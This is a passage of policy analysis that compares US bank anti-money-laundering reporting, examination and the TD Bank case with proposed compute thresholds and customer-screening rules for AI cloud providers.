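The Treasury has never adjusted the threshold for inflation. Ten thousand dollars in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 money, so the rule now covers much smaller sums than it did originally. Annual filings grew from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023, partly because of inflation and partly because software has become better at finding transactions to combine. If the threshold had kept up with prices, banks and other firms would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports in every year since 2014. Among reports that give an industry, the most common industries are grocery and convenience stores, restaurants and gas stations.

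In fiscal year 2023, law enforcement agencies accessed less than 3 percent of the reports filed over the previous ten years. A low share is expected, because agencies search the reports for a suspect's name, and most entries in such a database will never match. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96 percent of agencies with direct access had used the reports, and 76 percent thought a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime. However, about 90 percent said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and most of those said this would have been just as efficient.

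GAO concluded that FinCEN could cut the number of reports without making them less useful to investigators, but its own data give some reason to doubt this. A threshold of $20,000 would have eliminated 65 percent of the reports filed in 2023. Agencies opened more reports for $20,000 or less than for larger amounts, because there are so many more of the smaller ones, so raising the threshold would remove many reports that agencies open. IRS criminal investigators objected to GAO's conclusion partly for this reason. Exempting well-established, low-risk businesses might do less harm, and the IRS investigators supported that idea.

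GAO told Congress in 1994 that the number of reports "can and should be reduced" (*Money Laundering*). Bankers later backed a bill to triple the reporting threshold to $30,000, but GAO favored keeping it at $10,000 (American Banker's *Government Study Hurts Case for CTR Relief*). The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 required the Treasury to review the threshold and report by January 2022, but the Treasury had not done so by July 2024. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). FinCEN has since withdrawn a 2020 proposal to lower the separate threshold for collecting details of cross-border transactions (Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

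### Structuring

Splitting transactions counts as structuring, a federal crime since 1986, only if the purpose is to avoid a report. Structuring is illegal even if the money was earned legally. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what she earned has done nothing wrong, but she breaks the law if she earns $12,000 and holds back $3,000 to keep the bank from filing a report.

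There is good evidence that people respond to the threshold, but not of how many do. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. These are suspicions, and the count excludes any splitting that no institution noticed. Bank employees also told GAO that some customers who are uncomfortable giving their details cancel a large transaction or break it up. Some people who avoid the threshold may therefore be protecting their privacy rather than hiding a crime.

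Many investigators think the threshold is useful partly because criminals try to avoid it. A dealer who repeatedly deposits just under $10,000 is behaving oddly, and the bank may report him for it. This works only because banks must also report activity they find suspicious. A cash report requires no judgment, since a computer can add up the deposits and an examiner can check the total. Judgments about suspicion are harder to check, but a customer cannot look up in advance exactly what a bank will find suspicious. The November chip rule sets a fixed threshold but does not require anyone to report suspicious activity below it.

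### Total operations and speed

Some compute thresholds are set in FLOP, the total number of operations used to train a model, however long the training takes. Others are set in TPP, which measures how fast the chips can work, whether or not anyone is using them.

A worked example shows how far apart the two can be. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of these chips reach the limit of 12,000,000. Suppose all 760 work on one training run and achieve 40 percent of their maximum speed:

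760 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

At that rate, the chips would need a little over ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. With 8-bit numbers, the same chips can do twice as many operations per second, which would shorten the run to about five years. Their TPP would still be the same, because each operation has half as many bits. To finish the run in 90 days at 16 bits, a developer would need about 33,000 chips, more than 40 times the number needed to reach the TPP limit.

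The order for 2,000 chips for six months therefore looks large or small depending on the threshold:

| Threshold | What it measures | The order compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP (November 2026 US rule) | Speed available to restricted companies | 2.6 times the limit |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | Operations used to train a model | 1.3 times the threshold |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (revoked US order) | Operations used to train a model | About an eighth |
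| 10²⁰ operations per second (revoked US order) | Maximum speed of a cluster | About 2 percent |

The TPP limit catches moderate amounts of computing power, even if no training takes place. The government can set it low because it affects only restricted companies and their suppliers. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP catches only very large training runs, so it is better suited to a rule covering many kinds of customer. A provider knows the speed of the chips when it signs the contract, but it may not know the total number of operations until the customer's work ends.

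### Designing a compute threshold

Egan and Heim would base their scheme on total operations, which providers can estimate from their billing records. Most large customers would state their needs in the contract and complete the checks at the start. For the rest, the provider would keep a running total and issue warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the customer with 2,000 chips would need about two years to reach the first warning.

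A customer's running total can overstate the compute used to train a model, because developers also run experiments and repeat failed attempts. A project may use two to four times as many operations as its final training run, so a customer who has rented 10²⁶ operations may have trained a model with only a quarter of that. A compute rule also has to specify when the count resets. The cash total resets every day, which is too short for compute because a training run can last for months. If the count never reset, a company with many small projects would eventually cross any threshold.

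Egan and Heim expected compute customers to fall into two groups, with most far below the threshold, a few far above it and hardly any in between. If so, a threshold between the groups would catch few customers by accident, and anyone close to it would stand out. Cash is different, and about two-thirds of the reports in 2023 were for amounts between $10,000 and $20,000. Egan and Heim's expectation was reasonable in 2023, when only a handful of models were near the proposed threshold. It becomes less reliable as more companies train large models, and it probably never applied to a threshold as low as 760 chips, which would cost about $13 million a year to rent at $2 per chip-hour.

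Any fixed compute threshold will also become outdated much faster than the cash threshold. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, computing power grows as much in a year and a half as US prices did between 1972 and 2023. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has no formula for automatic updates, and one group of researchers has recommended raising it to 10²⁶. That would offset only about 20 months of growth.

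Raising the threshold as the largest models grow would conflict with the need to lower it as training becomes more efficient. Egan and Heim propose regular reviews, but the Treasury failed to finish a review that Congress had ordered, which suggests that these reviews would need a deadline with consequences for missing it. Nobody publishes an agreed measure of how much computing power it takes to build a dangerous model, whereas inflation has an official index.

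### Adding up use across providers

A compute customer could divide a large project into smaller ones that each stay below the threshold. Egan and Heim would make each provider responsible for noticing when several of its accounts belong to one customer, which providers probably already do to enforce their terms of service. The November chip rule partly addresses the problem by counting linked data centers together, similar to the 1987 rule on bank branches.

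Neither measure lets a provider see what a customer rents from unrelated companies. Ansari notes that each provider's records cover only its own service, and that software that detects AI training becomes less accurate when the work is spread over several providers. Slow connections between data centers discourage customers from splitting up a training run, but they matter less for running a finished model, because many copies can work independently.

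Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act gives banks a partial solution. It lets them tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Participation is voluntary, and banks must first register with FinCEN. A bank that sees a series of $9,000 deposits can then ask another whether it has seen the same. Under section 314(a), law enforcement can also have FinCEN ask banks across the country to look for a named suspect's accounts. In June 2026 the Treasury introduced measures to speed up the sharing of customer information between financial institutions, as part of its immigration enforcement (Baltimore Star's *US widens bank reporting rules tied to immigration efforts*). Cloud customers might reasonably fear that their data would also be put to new uses.

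Both sections start with a suspicion, and even banks do not routinely pool their records of small deposits. Enforcing a compute threshold across the industry would require someone to add up each large customer's use across all providers, including customers nobody suspects. US antitrust law makes it difficult for competitors to share these figures, because knowing how much each customer buys from a rival could help them divide the market or keep prices high.

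Egan and Heim recommend that the government publish guidance on what providers may share, or that Congress protect such sharing by law. They note that, according to US antitrust authorities, well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to be an antitrust problem. That precedent fits a warning about a suspicious customer better than a regular exchange of sales figures. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their customer lists without revealing the rest.

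Reporting to the government may be simpler for providers than reporting to each other. If each provider had to tell the Commerce Department when a customer reached 50 percent of the threshold, the department could see that a customer at 60 percent with each of two providers had crossed it. The reports would miss a customer who stayed below 50 percent with every provider, so the reporting level would have to be lower. The department would then receive more reports about harmless projects.

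Congress could also make it an offense to split computing work to avoid a threshold. Export regulations already forbid actions intended to evade them, which probably covers deliberate splitting to stay below the TPP limit. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the customer meant to avoid the threshold, and companies have ordinary reasons to use several providers, such as price, reliability and chip shortages. The provider or the government would also have to know that the orders came from the same customer. If two companies with different names placed the orders, nobody would know to add them together unless someone had identified the owner behind both.

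## Suspicious activity reports

Unlike the cash report, a suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgment. Nobody can define suspicion exactly, and banks have good reasons to report customers they barely suspect.

### What a bank must report

Under the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the duty applies to transactions of $5,000 or more, including smaller ones that add up to that sum. A bank must file if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

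- The money comes from crime, or the transaction is an attempt to disguise criminal money.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade bank secrecy rules, for example by structuring.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

"Reason to suspect" covers a bank that suspected nothing but had facts that should have made it suspicious, so a bank cannot protect itself by not looking. The bank does not have to work out which crime took place. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, part of the examiners' manual, leaves that to law enforcement. The manual also lists different dollar limits for some crimes. A bank must report crimes by its own insiders whatever the amount, and other crimes without an identifiable suspect if they involve $25,000 or more.

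The duty to report suspicious activity covers attempted transactions, so a bank may still have to report a customer it turns away, unlike a cloud company under the November 2026 chip rule.

The bank has 30 days to file after it detects facts that may justify a report, or up to 60 if it has no suspect. According to the FFIEC, this period starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when software first flags it. The money has often moved by then. For crimes in progress, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

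Bank employees may not tell the customer that a report exists. If someone subpoenas the report for a lawsuit, the bank must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN. The bank can still ask the customer about the underlying transactions. Regulators confirmed this in a joint statement on September 2, 2026 (Sanneh, 2026, *Agencies clarify banks may contact customers tied to SARs*).

Federal law also protects the bank and its staff from lawsuits over a report, including claims that they broke a contract with the customer. This protection covers voluntary reports too. A customer whom the bank reports by mistake will probably never find out and could do little about it, so filing too many reports carries almost no legal risk.

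### From an alert to an investigator

Suppose a landscaping company usually deposits about $3,000 a week in checks. One month it makes eight cash deposits of around $8,500 each, then wires $68,000 to an equipment dealer abroad.

The bank's software flags the deposits. FFIEC's examples of typical filters include one for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000 and another for $3,000 transactions that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. More advanced systems compare a customer with its own past behavior and with similar businesses.

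An analyst then compares the activity with what the bank knows about the company and searches the news for its name. If the owner sold used machinery for cash, for example, the analyst closes the alert. If nothing explains the deposits, the analyst sends the findings to an employee or committee with the authority to decide whether to file a report.

If the bank decides to file, it identifies the people and accounts involved and writes a narrative explaining what happened and why it looked suspicious. It submits the report electronically to FinCEN, tells its board of directors that it has filed, and keeps the supporting documents for five years.

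The report is then stored in a database that 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can access, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Their staff ran about 2.5 million searches that year through FinCEN's search tool. Federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems ran another 61 million, so many that much of the matching was probably automated.

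An IRS agent investigating the foreign dealer might search for its name a year later and find the landscaper. The agent can get the bank's supporting documents without a subpoena. Law enforcement may also ask the bank to keep the account open so investigators can keep watching the money, but the bank makes the final decision. The report may also go unread if no agent ever searches for either company.

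### How many reports investigators use

Banks and other firms filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2022, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, up 8 percent from the year before. Banks and credit unions filed 2.2 million of those. The different 12-month periods cannot easily explain the gap of 700,000 between the two 2025 totals, so they may not count the same filings.

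The best-known estimate of how often suspicious activity reports lead to follow-up from law enforcement comes from *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up. If that rate applied to all 19 banks, 1,000 alerts would produce 40 reports and one or two follow-ups. But the banks could not count investigators who read a report without contacting them, and the institute was arguing for changes to the rules.

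In GAO's 2020 survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, more than 72 percent of personnel said they had used bank secrecy reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, most often to identify new subjects or expand an existing case. The survey covered cash reports as well as suspicious activity reports, and it relied on investigators' memories. It also measured how many investigators used the database, not how many reports they used, so it does not contradict the banks' 4 percent. Most investigators could use the database even if most reports were never used.

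Figures from IRS criminal investigators have a similar limitation. In fiscal year 2025 they searched the database in 94 percent of their cases, and in nearly 80 percent the main subject appeared in a suspicious activity report (Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*). Many of those subjects would have come under investigation anyway. FinCEN reports that 11.7 percent of new IRS investigations began with a bank secrecy filing, and that about nine in ten of those filings were suspicious activity reports, so suspicious activity reports started roughly one IRS investigation in ten. That share is better evidence of the reports' value, although it leaves out cases in which a report supplied the decisive clue later.

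FinCEN also reports a 98 percent conviction rate for cases that used filings. That figure covers only investigations strong enough for the IRS to recommend prosecution, and FinCEN gives no rate for similar cases without filings.

The FBI linked suspicious activity or cash reports to 47.6 percent of its active organized crime drug investigations, 38.8 percent of its active complex financial crime investigations and 15.1 percent of its active international terrorism investigations. A link shows that a subject's name is in the database, but the FBI may have learned nothing new from it. About 20,000 suspicious activity reports, or 0.4 percent of the year's total, named the subject of an investigation in the five FBI programs that FinCEN lists. Other agencies also use the database, and a report may become useful years later, so 0.4 percent is far too low an estimate of total use.

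FinCEN's survey is the most favorable of these measures but also the weakest. About 1,400 users of the search tool responded, and 86 percent said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination. People who find a database useless are less likely to use it or to answer questions about it, and FinCEN warns about the low response rate.

### Defensive filing

Banks can face large fines for reporting too little but face almost no penalty for reporting too much. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts argued that heavier fines can therefore make the reporting system less informative.

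In Takáts's model, a bank monitors its customers and forms an uncertain opinion about each. The government cannot later check what the bank really believed. It can fine the bank only if laundering comes to light that the bank did not report. A simplified version of the bank's decision uses four quantities:

- *p* is the probability, in the bank's judgment, that the customer is laundering money.
- *q* is the chance that the government will discover the laundering without the bank's help.
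- *F* is the fine for not having reported it.
- *c* is the cost of filing a report.

The bank files when the expected fine, *p* × *q* × *F*, is larger than the cost of filing, *c*. It therefore reports every customer for whom *p* is greater than *c* / (*qF*).

Suppose a report costs $200 and the chance of discovery is 1 percent. With a fine of $200,000, the bank reports anyone it thinks at least 10 percent likely to be a launderer. With a fine of $2 million, the cutoff falls to 1 percent. Now suppose the bank has 100 customers with a 30 percent likelihood of laundering and 1,000 with a 2 percent likelihood:

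| Fine | Reports filed | Launderers among them | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| $2 million | 1,100 | 50 | 4.5% |

The larger fine brings in reports on 20 more launderers. But if investigators have time to examine only 100 reports and cannot tell the strong ones from the weak, they will find 30 launderers under the smaller fine and four or five under the larger one. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everybody, so the government learns nothing from the reports and the bank has no reason to monitor its customers carefully. With no fine, the bank reports nobody, so the best fine is somewhere in between. Takáts suggested reducing fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of $1,800 would raise the cutoff from 1 percent back to 10 percent.

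In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties, including one against TD Bank in October 2024, and filings of suspicious activity reports reached a record. This is consistent with the model, in which penalties lead banks to file more reports, but does not prove it. More fraud or better software would also increase filings, and filings were already rising before the TD Bank penalty.

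A better test would be whether the average report has become less useful, but the published figures are not enough to determine that. Of the cases that the IRS recommended for prosecution, 87.3 percent had a filing on the main subject between 2022 and 2024, and 88.6 percent did between 2023 and 2025. This percentage could rise even if banks were choosing customers at random, because the more people they report, the more likely it is that any given suspect will be among them.

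In the model, someone also has to work through the reports, but investigators often search them for a name. A thousand weak reports about other people don't hide a strong one about the suspect in such a search. Defensive filing does more damage when investigators use the reports to find new suspects, because they have to pick out the few good leads. Defensive filing also puts many innocent people into a government database.

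### The October 2025 guidance

Banks' response to official advice is more direct evidence of caution. In October 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Banks came to treat this suggestion as a duty to review each reported customer again.

On October 9, 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators issued guidance to correct this and two other misunderstandings. A bank does not need a separate review after each report if its normal monitoring is good enough to catch further activity. Cash transactions near $10,000 do not require a report unless the bank has reason to think the customer is avoiding the threshold. A bank also does not have to document a decision not to file, although the examiners' manual had told banks to. In FinCEN's announcement (2025), a Treasury official said the reports should help law enforcement without "overwhelming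 the system with noise".

The guidance did not change the law. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would go further by reserving enforcement mostly for "significant or systemic" failures, and the Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, according to Morrison Foerster. Neither proposal would change the definition of a suspicious transaction. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, says FinCEN's proposal does not reform the reporting requirements themselves.

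If Takáts is right, banks that expect fewer penalties for missed reports should file fewer reports, and a larger share of them should be useful. The guidance came too late to change the 2025 totals much, so the figures for 2026 and 2027 will be a better test.

### What a compute provider could notice

Banks know roughly what laundering looks like because investigators have studied many real cases, and FinCEN regularly publishes warning signs from the reports it receives. Its *Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion Linked to Suspected Human Smuggling*, for example, drew on filings from 2023 to 2025 and listed signs such as payments along common migration routes between people with no verifiable relationship, and unusually large amounts of cash near the southwest border.

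Compute providers have no comparable collection of cases. They do have some information about every customer, even without looking at the customer's code or data:

| What the provider can observe | What might worry it | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours far above the stated need | A larger project than the customer admitted | Failed runs and extra experiments |
| Thousands of closely connected chips running for weeks | Training of a large model | Lawful training or scientific simulation |
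| A change from training to running a model | Undisclosed use of a new model | A product launch |
| Payment by an unrelated company | A front company | An investor or parent company paying the bill |
| Logins or large data transfers abroad | A hidden foreign user | Traveling staff or a research partner |
| A sudden surge in running a model | Automated hacking | A busy season, or a security firm testing its own clients |

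Providers can learn a fair amount about a project's size from these observations, and something about who is behind it, but very little about its purpose. Egan and Heim accept that providers can see only high-level measures, and propose using them as a reason to ask the customer more questions. They also suggest that technical methods might let customers prove how they had used their chips without revealing anything else.

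A provider can learn more when it runs the model for the customer than when it only rents out hardware. Goemans and colleagues describe automated monitoring that would keep and inspect logs only when a precise filter detected a specific kind of misuse, such as work on pathogens. Similar checks on customers who run their own software on rented chips might require advances in confidential computing, and even then might not be legal or affordable at the necessary scale.

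One known case supports this distinction. In the fall of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a hacking system around Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic detected the operation and could examine what the group had asked its model to do. A company that had only rented chips to the group would have seen that it was using them heavily, but not what for.

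### Egan and Heim's high-risk profiles

Egan and Heim do not ask providers to recognize a dangerous project, only customers who match the government's high-risk profiles. The profiles might include:

- companies and people under US sanctions, companies on the Entity List, and others whom export controls bar from buying advanced chips;
- customers with strong links to a "country of concern", such as owners or directors with significant ties to it, managers affiliated with its research institutions, or large data transfers to or from it;
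- customers who cannot show clearly where their money comes from;
- customers from countries on FATF's high-risk list, which in August 2023 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar;
- customers who ask for much more computing power than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

Most of these factors concern who the customer is. They would help find a foreign military's front company but not a domestic group planning an attack, because such a group might have clear funding and no foreign ties. The last factor would also flag leading AI companies whenever they greatly increased their scale. The government probably wants to know about such projects, but they are not suspicious in the sense banks use.

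A provider can check whether a customer matches a profile more consistently than it can judge whether the customer is suspicious, and an inspector can verify that the provider made the check. But if the profile is published, a customer can study it to avoid matching it. The company ordering 2,000 chips would match a profile if its holding companies concealed the source of its money, but it might not match any if its owners hired a credible investor to pose as the source.

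Profiles based on nationality or research connections would also produce reports on many scientists who have done nothing wrong. A ban on telling customers about the reports would make these mistakes hard to correct, since a researcher who did not know she had been reported could not explain an old university post to the agency.

### How many alarms would be false

The rarity of harmful customers is a problem even for a good detection system. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

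Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers and 5 of them plan serious harm. Its system flags 90 percent of the harmful customers and only 2 percent of the others:

- True alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False alarms: 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The system flags about 204 customers, of whom 4 or 5 are harmful, so each flagged customer has about a 2 percent chance (4.5 / 204) of being harmful. Refusing everyone on the list would turn away more than 40 innocent customers for each harmful one.

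At four hours per customer, one employee could review the list in about five months. But if the provider ran the system every month and got a new set of false alarms each time, it would need at least five people.

The results improve considerably if the provider can first narrow the group of customers it screens. Suppose the 5 harmful customers are all among the 200 largest. The same system, applied only to those 200, would produce about 4 false alarms and 4 or 5 true ones. This is a strong argument for limiting reports to large orders, as long as harmful projects need large amounts of computing power. If they don't, the limit would reduce the provider's work but miss harmful customers who place small orders.

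Nobody has measured a detection rate or a false alarm rate for harmful compute use, and a 90 percent detection rate is probably generous for a provider that cannot see the customer's data. The calculation also assumes that someone reviews the alarms before any are reported to the government. Takáts's model suggests that a provider facing a large fine for failing to report would send in all 204 names. Twenty such providers would file about 4,100 reports, roughly 90 of them on harmful customers.

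### Who would read the reports

Egan and Heim note that the AI sector has no established bodies for policing access to cloud computing. Banks send their reports to FinCEN, and hundreds of agencies search them because those agencies already investigate fraud, drug dealing and tax evasion. A report that a customer may be training a dangerous model would often not describe a crime. The Bureau of Industry and Security could use reports about foreign front companies, and the FBI could use reports about hacking, but no agency is clearly responsible for most other reports.

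The Commerce Department unit that Egan and Heim propose could receive the reports and draw on the expertise of FinCEN and the Bureau of Industry and Security. Four thousand reports a year would be a tiny number by FinCEN's standards, so the unit could probably read them all. Before the reports started to arrive, it would need to hire engineers who could tell whether a customer's explanation made technical sense. By the end of 1985, the IRS was receiving four times as many cash reports as it had built its processing center to handle.

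The unit would also need the power to question other providers. In fiscal year 2025, law enforcement used section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act to send financial institutions 1,065 requests covering 6,883 subjects. The institutions found 64,259 matches, or about nine per subject. With a similar power over compute providers, the unit could learn that the people behind the order for 2,000 chips had placed five more orders elsewhere under other company names. Because the search starts with a named suspect, providers would not have to share their customer lists with each other.

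Congress would probably have to pass a law to make suspicious activity reporting work for compute providers. Cloud contracts promise customers confidentiality, and the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies that offer computing services to the public may voluntarily tell the government about their customers. Banks can report a customer on suspicion alone because a statute protects them from lawsuits over such reports. Without similar protection, a compute provider's lawyers might advise it to refuse a suspicious customer's order without reporting it.

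## How examiners supervise banks, and what compute regulators could borrow

A bank that ignores a suspicious customer may have to explain why at its next examination, but no examiner would visit a cloud company that ignored warning signs about the order for 2,000 chips.

An examination is a regular government inspection, carried out whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. An audit may cover the same records, but the auditor works for the bank or for a firm the bank has hired. Officials open an investigation when they suspect a violation, and it may end in a fine or a criminal charge. Certification is a company's own statement to the government that it complies with the rules. Examiners can require a bank to fix problems long before a prosecutor would have a case, and the bank cannot fire them as it could an auditor.

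### Who examines whom

FinCEN leaves most inspections to other agencies. The OCC examines national banks, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve divide the state banks between them, and the NCUA examines credit unions. The IRS examines casinos and many other businesses that have no federal financial regulator.

Federal law requires these banking agencies to review a bank's AML program in every examination cycle, which usually lasts 12 months, or 18 for a smaller bank in good condition. According to FFIEC's *Developing the BSA/AML Examination Plan*, examiners of large banks may spread the work over the whole cycle and review one business line or system at a time, such as private banking or the software used to detect suspicious activity.

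Examination reports belong to the regulator, and the bank may not publish them. News of a serious problem could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, and managers speak more openly to examiners if their answers stay private. The disadvantage is that when a bank fails, outsiders usually cannot tell whether examiners missed the problem or found it and did not get it fixed.

### An examination from start to finish

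Examiners first decide where to look. Under FFIEC's *Risk-Focused BSA/AML Supervision*, they read the bank's own risk assessment, its latest independent test, earlier findings and management's response to them. They also look up the reports the bank has filed with FinCEN. Then they write a plan and send the bank a letter asking for the records they need. A bank that has recently taken on many foreign customers gets more attention than a small one whose business has not changed. If a bank has no adequate risk assessment, the examiners must produce one themselves.

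A good independent test lets examiners do less testing themselves. They first check that the testers had no conflict of interest and covered all the bank's main risks, and they must be able to see the working papers. This saves the government a lot of work, but a careless auditor can mislead the examiners. In a 2012 appeal, the OCC's ombudsman upheld a private criticism of a bank whose audit reports were late and incomplete. He added that 18 months between tests might be too long even for a low-risk bank if some of its customers were high-risk. But he found that the examiners had not fully supported some of their conclusions.

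The banking agencies have no quotas for suspicious activity reports. Examiners are not supposed to criticize a bank merely because it files fewer reports than similar banks, but they should ask about large changes in the number it files. That policy ought to discourage defensive filing, though a banker who expects questions about a sudden drop may still prefer to keep filing.

Next, the examiners test whether the program works as the bank describes it. They might pull the files of some new customers to see whether the bank verified their identities, or compare the cash reports the bank filed with its list of large cash transactions. They might also take a sample of alerts and ask how analysts decided which ones to report. Examiners must do some testing in every cycle, but they can do it by reviewing summary reports instead of individual files.

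The OCC (2025) issued separate, lighter examination procedures for community banks, and its examiners have used them since February 1, 2026. Examiners can decide whether to test individual transactions, according to PCBB (2026), a company that serves small banks. The OCC also no longer collects yearly data on money-laundering risk from these banks.

Finally, examiners decide how serious their findings are. If they check 100 new accounts and find two without a birth date, they would probably call these isolated violations, which the bank can correct without further consequences. If 40 accounts lack a birth date because the software lets employees skip that box, the violation is systemic. FFIEC's *Developing Conclusions and Finalizing the Exam* tells examiners to consider how many violations there are, whether they share a cause, and whether they weaken the bank's monitoring. Even a few violations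 can be systemic if they are severe enough.

The agencies can respond in increasingly serious ways, which FFIEC's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering Requirements* describes:

1. Examiners raise a concern informally with the bank's managers.
2. They criticize the bank in writing to its board or senior managers, often naming a matter that it must correct.
3. They cite a violation of the law in the examination report.
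4. The agency takes enforcement action, which can be a private agreement or a public order.
5. The agency issues a cease and desist order, a binding public order to fix the program.

The agencies can add a fine, FinCEN can impose its own, and the Justice Department can prosecute. The agencies must also consider a bank's AML record when it applies to merge, which gives a growing bank a strong reason to resolve its AML problems.

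The law requires the agencies to issue a cease and desist order if a bank has no adequate program, or if it fails to correct a substantial problem that examiners have reported to its board or senior managers. They make an exception for repairs that take longer than planned, such as replacing an automated system, as long as the bank has made acceptable progress. The exception is reasonable because software projects often run late, but a bank could delay an order by starting one long project after another.

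### TD Bank

TD Bank is the tenth-largest bank in the United States. In 2013, FinCEN and the OCC penalized it for failing to report suspicious activity connected with a Ponzi scheme. On October 10, 2024, it became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) gives the fullest account of the years in between. The bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account.

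TD's monitoring software compared transactions with scenarios, patterns of activity that trigger an alert. When the bank installed the software in 2008, it used some of the vendor's standard scenarios without checking whether they suited its business. The software left most checks unmonitored, along with almost all domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House, the network that US banks use for wages and bills. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks’ Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) dates the gap in monitoring to 2008 or earlier.

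Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD Bank did not automatically screen 92 percent of its transactions. These were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74 percent of the total by value, according to the International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence*. Most of that money was surely legitimate, because it included ordinary wages and household bills, but the bank had no automatic way to find the rest. FinCEN identified about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions that the bank had failed to report on time or accurately.

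TD monitored some other payments ineffectively. It monitored Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone, using scenarios written for wire transfers. One scenario required at least $10,000 to arrive in an account within five business days. Zelle limited transfers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days, so few suspicious payments were likely to trigger an alert.

Managers knew of gaps in the bank's monitoring. In 2011 they paused a scenario used to detect large cash deposits by businesses. The pause was supposed to be temporary but lasted at least ten years. In 2012 employees proposed monitoring domestic clearing-house transfers, and a senior manager turned them down. In 2017 the manager who later headed the US program learned that the bank did not typically monitor checks.

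TD kept AML spending roughly flat from 2017 to 2019 while its business grew, and the heads of the program sometimes listed flat costs as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. More than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review in 2018. The next year, executives learned that the bank had never assigned a risk score to 1.6 million customers. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk, but the executives recommended against a special effort to deal with the group.

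Branch employees could see some of the laundering. Da Ying Sze, who laundered money for drug dealers, often brought bags of cash into branches and moved more than $400 million through TD. He and his associates gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Some employees reported members of the network internally, but an AML manager told them they could stop reporting for six months because an investigation was already open. When a 2020 report listed a clothing company from the network among TD's biggest cash customers, the head of the US program only asked to receive the report quarterly instead of monthly.

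Federal regulators and TD Bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its transaction monitoring over the decade before the plea. But FinCEN found that, with limited exceptions, TD's managers did not tell regulators how large the gaps were. Managers cited the Zelle scenarios to at least one regulator as evidence of monitoring, without mentioning the dollar thresholds. In 2019 the executives who discussed the 1.6 million unscored customers also talked about agreeing on what to tell regulators.

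In August 2023, a comparison between the old software and its replacement showed managers how much the old system had missed. Executives saw at least four presentations about the difference over the next six months but did not notify regulators. TD began to deal with the gaps only after a regulator learned of them. Examiners apparently knew for years that the monitoring was weak but not that it left out most of the bank's transactions.

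Some of the usual tests cannot reveal such a gap. An examiner who samples alerts sees only transactions that the software has screened, so even if TD had handled every alert perfectly, the examiner would have learned nothing about the other 92 percent. Sampling from a list of all transactions is much more effective. If an examiner had picked five at random and looked for each in the monitoring system, the chance of finding all five would have been 0.08⁵, or about 1 in 300,000.

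Examination records are confidential, so the public does not know whether anyone tried this. TD also upgraded its software from 2016 to 2019 and then started to replace it, so it usually had a repair under way. The exception for long projects may therefore have helped it avoid an earlier order.

TD's independent testing would have been a poor guide for examiners. Some of its internal audits checked only whether controls existed, not whether anyone used them properly. In 2020 the auditors did rate the AML function high-risk and report that half of the required scenario reviews had been overdue for three years, but reports to the board's audit committee generally did not highlight AML findings.

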